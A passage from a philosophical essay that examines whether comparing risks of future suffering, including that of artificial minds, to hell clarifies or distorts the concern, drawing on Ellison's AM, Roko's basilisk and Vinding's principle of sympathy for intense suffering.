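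The resemblance to damnation is a reason to worry about different things, but it isn't a reason to worry less. An engineer who fears AM will check whether a system is hostile, but a system that isn't hostile could still suffer. An engineer who fears a new kind of factory farm will ask whether the system can suffer, who profits from running it and whether anyone would notice its distress.

The imagery of hell can also mislead people. They fear hell, like the basilisk, as a danger to themselves, so they may overlook victims such as animals and artificial minds. Hell also implies that the victims did something wrong. People who call a laboratory a hell do not usually mean this, but the implication may still make them look for somebody to blame.

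There is little direct evidence that the stories have these effects, but an experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could give some volunteers a story like Ellison's and others a description of an indifferent industry, then ask both groups how they would divide a budget among safeguards.

Someone who uses the imagery could also reply that malice deserves extra attention, because a sadist has a reason to make machines suffer more than a business requires and an indifferent company does not. If intended suffering were ten times less likely than incidental suffering but a hundred times worse, its expected harm would be ten times greater, and a story about a tormentor would point people towards the larger danger. These figures are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones. Without an estimate of how much of the danger is malicious, the distortion argument can't show that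 people give malice too much attention.

Hell imagery may express how bad something is rather than forecast what will happen. A soldier who says that war is hell means that it is about as bad as anything can be, and perhaps that nobody should speak lightly of it. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* quotes a description of humanity in the nuclear age as "face to face with a second death, the death of mankind". In Revelation, the second death is the lake of fire. Nuclear weapons were dangerous whatever words people used to describe them, and this phrase conveys what is at stake better than a casualty estimate would.

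On this view, a writer who compares a future industry to hell does so out of moral seriousness, to convey how bad the suffering would be, and makes no claim about how likely it is. A critic who objects that no devil would run the industry has misunderstood the comparison.

The defence works only if the writer separates how bad the suffering would be from how likely it is. Strong language can make a small probability feel large, and readers may come to feel that doubting the forecast is callous. Invoking hell to frighten politicians, as one forum post recommended, is also different from using it to describe something terrible. A serious writer should be willing to say both that the suffering would be hellish and that it will probably never happen.

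### Without the tormentor, the guilt and the eternity

The comparison with damnation depends mostly on three features, so one way to test the concern is to remove them. In its full version, the concern is that a machine will punish people eternally for something they did.

If there is no tormentor, minds could still suffer without anyone wanting them to. The threat in Roko's basilisk disappears, because there is nobody to make it or to bargain with. The question becomes whether some useful process could hurt the minds it depends on.

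Without the victims' guilt, there is no offence to punish or forgive, and the old disputes about whether finite people can deserve endless pain no longer apply. Removing the guilt also removes retribution as a possible excuse for the suffering, which makes the concern stronger as a moral complaint.

Eternity matters most to the calculation because endless punishment makes the stakes infinite. Suffering that stops when a machine wears out or a company goes bankrupt is finite, so people can compare it with other harms in the ordinary way, although very large finite numbers can still produce a version of Pascal's mugging.

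The remaining claim is that future technology might cause more suffering than has ever occurred, that the victims would have done nothing to cause it, and that people alive now could make it less likely. The claim requires no belief about God, but it could still be false. Artificial minds may be unable to feel pain, or pain may turn out to be useless for building them. Humanity may never spread beyond Earth, or later generations may prevent the suffering without our help. Evidence about computers, economics and politics bears on these possibilities, unlike evidence about the history of hell.

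There also remains the moral question of how much extreme suffering should count against other things of value. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding holds that people should give priority to those who are, or will be, suffering extremely. He states this principle without reference to who caused the suffering, whether the victims deserved it or how long it lasts. Someone who gives more weight to happiness or freedom will rank suffering risks lower than Vinding would, but a person could hold either view without having heard of damnation.
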